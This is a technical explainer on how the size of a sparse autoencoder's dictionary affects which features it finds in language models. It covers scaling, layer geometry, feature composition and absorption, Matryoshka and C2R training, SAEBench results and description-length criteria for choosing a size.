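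When β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. When β is smaller, extra latents are more useful for refining common features than for starting on rare ones, so the number of features covered grows only as m^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, and a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many features.

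A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α, and every other feature needed only one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features, because nearly all the rest went to the manifold. All of those latents could be alive, so a count of live latents would not show how few features the dictionary covered.

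Whether this happens in real models depends on the shape of their manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the researchers measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Every point on a hollow sphere is equally far from the center, as if the feature always had the same strength. When the researchers let the distance vary, the loss leveled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this case more realistic, and it would make β effectively very large.

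The value of α is also uncertain. Zipf's law would put it near 0, which is harmless for any positive β. Michaud and colleagues speculated from published scaling laws for language models that α might be between 0.07 and 0.34, which would be above the β of the hollow spheres. They also measured how quickly latents become rarer in two *Gemma Scope* SAEs and interpreted the slopes, −0.57 and −0.74, as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition the slope is −(1+α), so these figures would make α negative. They also warn that latents may not match features one to one.

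A more direct check is to look for latents with nearly identical decoder directions, which should be common if many latents crowd onto a low-dimensional manifold. Michaud and colleagues did not find many in *Gemma Scope*. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, and in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbors were all dead. This is evidence against large-scale crowding on simple curves in these SAEs, but latents spread over a higher-dimensional manifold would be harder to spot, and the researchers left the question open.

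### Returns that differ by layer

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested how geometry affects real SAEs, using 844 from *Gemma Scope* that cover all 68 layers of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew, which corresponds to the 0.18 in the formula for GPT-4. On separate text, they measured the geometry of the layer's activation vectors, including their intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways the vectors can vary around a given point) and their curvature (how far they bend away from a flat surface).

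The benefit of size varied widely between layers, and geometry predicted most of the variation. In the larger model, a single measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation. Geometry changes with depth, so the researchers checked whether depth alone could explain the pattern. They fitted each formula with blocks of neighboring layers left out, then used it to predict those layers. In both models, intrinsic dimension and curvature together gave better predictions than every formula based only on depth.

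In real layers, intrinsic dimension and curvature rise and fall together, so the researchers also built 150 artificial manifolds in which they varied each one separately, and trained SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents on them. Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the SAEs grew, while curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest size. SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. Curved ones are probably harder because a few active latents can only combine into a flat patch, which fits a curved surface less closely farther from the point where they touch. This is one possible explanation for the error floor that Gao and colleagues found.

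Most Gemma layers had SAEs of only two sizes, and the larger SAEs were trained on more data, so the estimates do not separate the effect of size from that of extra training. The estimates are also of reconstruction error, so they do not show whether latents were crowding onto manifolds or whether the extra latents were interpretable.

Even so, the results make it harder to compare studies. In Gemma, extra latents helped less in the middle layers than about five-sixths of the way through the network. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude, and Gao and colleagues used activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Activation vectors in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model have 3,584 numbers at every layer, so going from 16,384 latents to 131,072 always raises the expansion factor from about 4.6 to 37, but how much this improves the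 reconstruction depends on the layer.

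## 2024 to 2026: whether larger dictionaries find more basic features

The San Francisco and earthquake latents in Claude 3 Sonnet suggested that a larger dictionary can both refine what a smaller one covers and add new subjects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues measured how much of each happens in a smaller language model. They also tested whether the latents in a larger dictionary are more basic, and found that many look like combinations of concepts a smaller dictionary represents separately.

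### Moving latents between dictionaries

The researchers trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. The number of latents doubled from each SAE to the next, from 768 to 98,304, so the expansion factor rose from 1 to 128. The squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. The first doubling cut the error by 18% and the last by 6%.

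The researchers tested what the extra latents contributed using a method they call stitching. A reconstruction is a sum of contributions from separate latents, so they could copy a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now adds it twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

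Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the researchers sorted them by decoder direction. They counted a latent as novel if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. In GPT-2 small, latents below this threshold tended to lower the error, while those above it tended to raise it. They had to use 0.4 for Gemma 2, so the threshold is a rule of thumb that depends on the model.

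By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE (43%) had no close match in the smallest. Adding all of them to the smallest SAE lowered its error by almost 10%. Random differences between training runs can't explain most of these novel latents, because about 94% of latents had a match in another SAE of the same size. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smallest SAE's error was 22% higher than on other tokens, compared with 13% higher for the SAE that had the latent.

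The other 879 latents had to replace latents in the smaller SAE. The researchers linked each one to every similar latent there and swapped the linked groups, which usually reduced the number of active latents. They converted the 768-latent SAE in stages into a 12,288-latent one by adding novel latents and then swapping groups. A small dictionary therefore misses information, but a lower error doesn't show that each novel latent corresponds to one feature of the model.

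### Latents that combine others

As in the one-layer model of 2023, some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. This suggested feature composition, in which one latent combines separate features that occur together.

Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each color and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. As with "the" in physics text, the sparsity penalty favors the combined latents, even though they add no information.

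To test whether an SAE's latents combine more basic features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, instead of on activation vectors. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt 49,152 decoder directions from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German topics and words starting with a capital E, among others. For each of 1,000 latents, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of its meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

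The meta-latents closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so a dictionary 16 times as large seemed to contain many mixtures of what the smaller one had already found. This is evidence against the idea that SAEs approach an idealized set of basic features as they grow.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% might include something specific to Einstein that no mixture of general topics supplies, or the meta-SAE might just be too small or too sparse to explain more. The model could also have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to those for related subjects, as the 2023 study proposed. The matching test can't rule this out, because "scientists" and "German" are enough to pick Einstein out from four random latents. The meta-SAE's size is also a choice, so the parts it finds are not necessarily basic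 either.

### Gaps in general latents

Composition can merge independent features. A different problem arises when one feature implies another, as the feature for the word "short" implies the feature for words starting with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that the latent for the general feature often stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. They called this feature absorption.

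Let g and s be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", where s occurs only together with g. As with "the" and physics, one latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct g + s with a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents (about 1.41 instead of 2). Here, that latent is the one for "short".

The general latent must now stay off for "short", which it does if its encoder row changes from g to g − s. Its score is then still 1 when only g is present, but 1 − 1 = 0 when both g and s are. This arrangement and the original both reconstruct the input perfectly, so training favors this one, which has the lower sparsity penalty. The general latent now activates for words that start with S, except "short".

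Absorption can occur even when a dictionary has exactly one latent per feature. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they were independent, but when one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature. TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty, did the same in a similar test, because using one latent in place of two allows another latent to be active.

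The researchers found a real case in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. One latent responds to most words starting with S, but not to "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder direction is about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's is, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off greatly weakened Gemma's prediction that "short" starts with S. Switching it off had no significant effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

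They then measured an absorption rate across hundreds of SAEs. They started with the words whose first letter a simple classifier could read from the activations. The rate is the share of these words for which the main latents for that letter were inactive and one other latent clearly supplied the first-letter information instead. It was higher in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active. The measure probably understates absorption, because it misses cases where the main latent responds weakly or several other latents supply the information together.

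A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, and a general latent can then fail to respond to the cases they cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The closest latent in a dictionary of 1,000 did not respond to "Lily", which had its own latent. An analyst using the larger dictionary could wrongly conclude that the model does not treat Lily as a female name.

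### What improves with width

These faults matter less if larger dictionaries are still more useful overall. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Their main comparison, on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, used dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, or expansion factors of roughly 2, 7 and 28.

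Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved with dictionary size. The interpretability scores measure how well a language model can describe a latent and then use that description to predict which passages activate it. Narrow latents may score well because they are easy to describe. For example, "the name Lily" is a more exact description than "female words". High scores also don't guarantee that an SAE has learned much. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

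Absorption worsened with size for every design, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAEs described below. Most designs also became worse at isolating a concept in a few latents. In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to recognize professions from data in which profession and gender were linked. They then switched off a few latents related to gender and checked whether the classifier relied less on gender. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, even when the researchers varied how many latents they switched off. Splitting and absorption could explain this, since they spread information about gender over more latents.

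All the SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the larger ones had less data per latent. Longer training might therefore narrow the gap. The results for concepts such as professions and spelling also differed considerably in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that probably represents those concepts less well.

### Training that protects general latents

Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. In the main version that Bussmann and colleagues trained, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation vector by themselves, as do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

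This can penalize absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the first 2,048 latents, including one for "starts with S", and a latent for "short" comes later. If the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short", the smallest dictionary cannot use the later latent to compensate, so its error rises. This penalty applies only if the two latents first appear in different dictionaries, which depends partly on the sizes the researcher chooses.

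The table compares this design with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token but lets the number for each token vary. Both dictionaries have about 65,000 latents, with an average of 40 active per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

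Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, which is expected because absorption and splitting help an ordinary SAE use its active latents efficiently.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single dictionary and adds a penalty computed over a batch of tokens. It pairs each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar. For each latent in the pair, it squares the activations, sums them over the batch and takes the square root, then adds the two results. The penalty is weighted more heavily when the two directions are similar and is zero when they are perpendicular, so it should not affect unrelated latents.

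Suppose a general feature occurs on 100 tokens and a specific one occurs on 36 of them, both with strength 1. With separate latents, the new measure is √100 + √36 = 16. With full absorption, the general latent is active on 64 tokens and the specific latent has an activation of √2 on 36, so the measure is √64 + √72, or about 16.5. The L1 penalty is about 115 with absorption and 136 with separate latents, so it favors absorption, while the new measure favors separate latents.

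Jin and colleagues report that their method reduces splitting and absorption while preserving reconstruction quality. Their mathematical guarantee covers a pair of latents and holds only if the general feature is strong enough relative to the specific one. In their SAEs with 65,536 latents, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met this condition. At the median strength they measured, the method's penalty would counteract absorption only once the specific latent had taken over about a tenth of the general feature.

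### Useful and wasteful splitting

Splitting isn't always a fault. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l", which are easy to identify and may be more useful than a single latent for both. But it is hard to decide when an extra latent is worthwhile.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a given accuracy. For each active latent, the description has to specify which latent it is and how active it is. With m latents in the dictionary and B bits for each activation, the length per token is at most about:

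L0 × (B + log₂ m)

For an SAE on GPT-2 small with 25,000 latents, 65 active per token and 7 bits per activation, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation vector at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. A dictionary could also have a latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one latent would be active at a time, but the formula gives about 2,000 bits, nearly all of them needed to identify that latent. (The paper's figure for this case is 13,993, which multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) The comparison is rough because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, while the other two descriptions are exact.

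Doubling the dictionary adds one bit to the description for each active latent. For the 25,000-latent SAE, doubling would shorten the description only if it reduced the number of active latents by about three without raising the error.

The same idea can separate useful combinations from wasteful ones. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. Reporting which of two separate latents are active takes an average of 0.94 bits per token. A dictionary could instead use three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together. If A and B are independent, the three latents take 0.95 bits, so the combination is wasteful. If A and B occur together on 5% of tokens, the three latents take 0.86 bits, so the combination is worthwhile. The L1 penalty would favor the three latents in both cases.

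But the description-length criterion does not automatically prevent absorption. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the general feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. Describing which latents are active takes 1.10 bits per input with separate latents and 1.01 with absorption, so absorption gives the shorter description. If the description mentions the specific latent only when the general one is active, keeping the general latent intact takes 0.99 bits, which is shorter still. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest hierarchical SAEs that could use this kind of description.

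One test of the description-length criterion compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Very wide, sparse dictionaries had latents resembling whole digits, and narrow ones had latents for small fragments. An intermediate dictionary gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share. This is a sensible result for simple images, but it doesn't show that the criterion would select the features a language model uses.

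Another way to detect wasteful splitting is to check whether the number of features keeps rising as the dictionary grows. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* with a small network of 64 neurons. Each of the network's three tasks was to decide whether a group of four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They varied the expansion factor from 0.5 to 16.

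The researchers calculated an "effective" number of features from each latent's share of the total activation. This number is ten if ten latents have equal shares, and close to one if a single latent has nearly all the activation. Rarely used latents therefore add little. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at some point, but the effective number was 5,600.

In the small network, the effective number of features leveled off as the dictionary grew when the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1. At 0.01 it kept rising at every size tested, which the researchers attributed to feature splitting. At 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. So enlarging the dictionary does not have to keep raising the count, at least for a network with a few simple tasks.

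Bereska and colleagues found that the level at which the count settles shifts with the SAE's settings, so it is not a count of the network's true features. They recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs, so a stable count reached under strong sparsity pressure could come from a dictionary whose general latents fail to fire on some inputs they should cover.

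### Choosing a size

None of these tests gives a standard expansion factor. Leask and colleagues recommend training SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. Their comparison of expansion factors from 1 to 128 supports this recommendation. On eight datasets, they looked for the single latent that best predicted a property such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. Accuracy did not rise steadily with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets. When they tried to remove one concept without affecting others, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size.

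Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, which is one reason researchers use public collections such as *Gemma Scope* or try nested dictionaries. The number of active latents (L0) also matters. Karvonen and colleagues advise comparing SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity. They found an L0 of 50 to 150 to be a reasonable compromise across tasks.

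The best dictionary size also depends on how much detail the researcher needs. *ELROND*, the 2026 study of an image generator, chose the smallest of its six dictionaries, which had the highest share of latents in use. But the largest had about six times as many in use, so a researcher looking for rarer details might have chosen a larger one.
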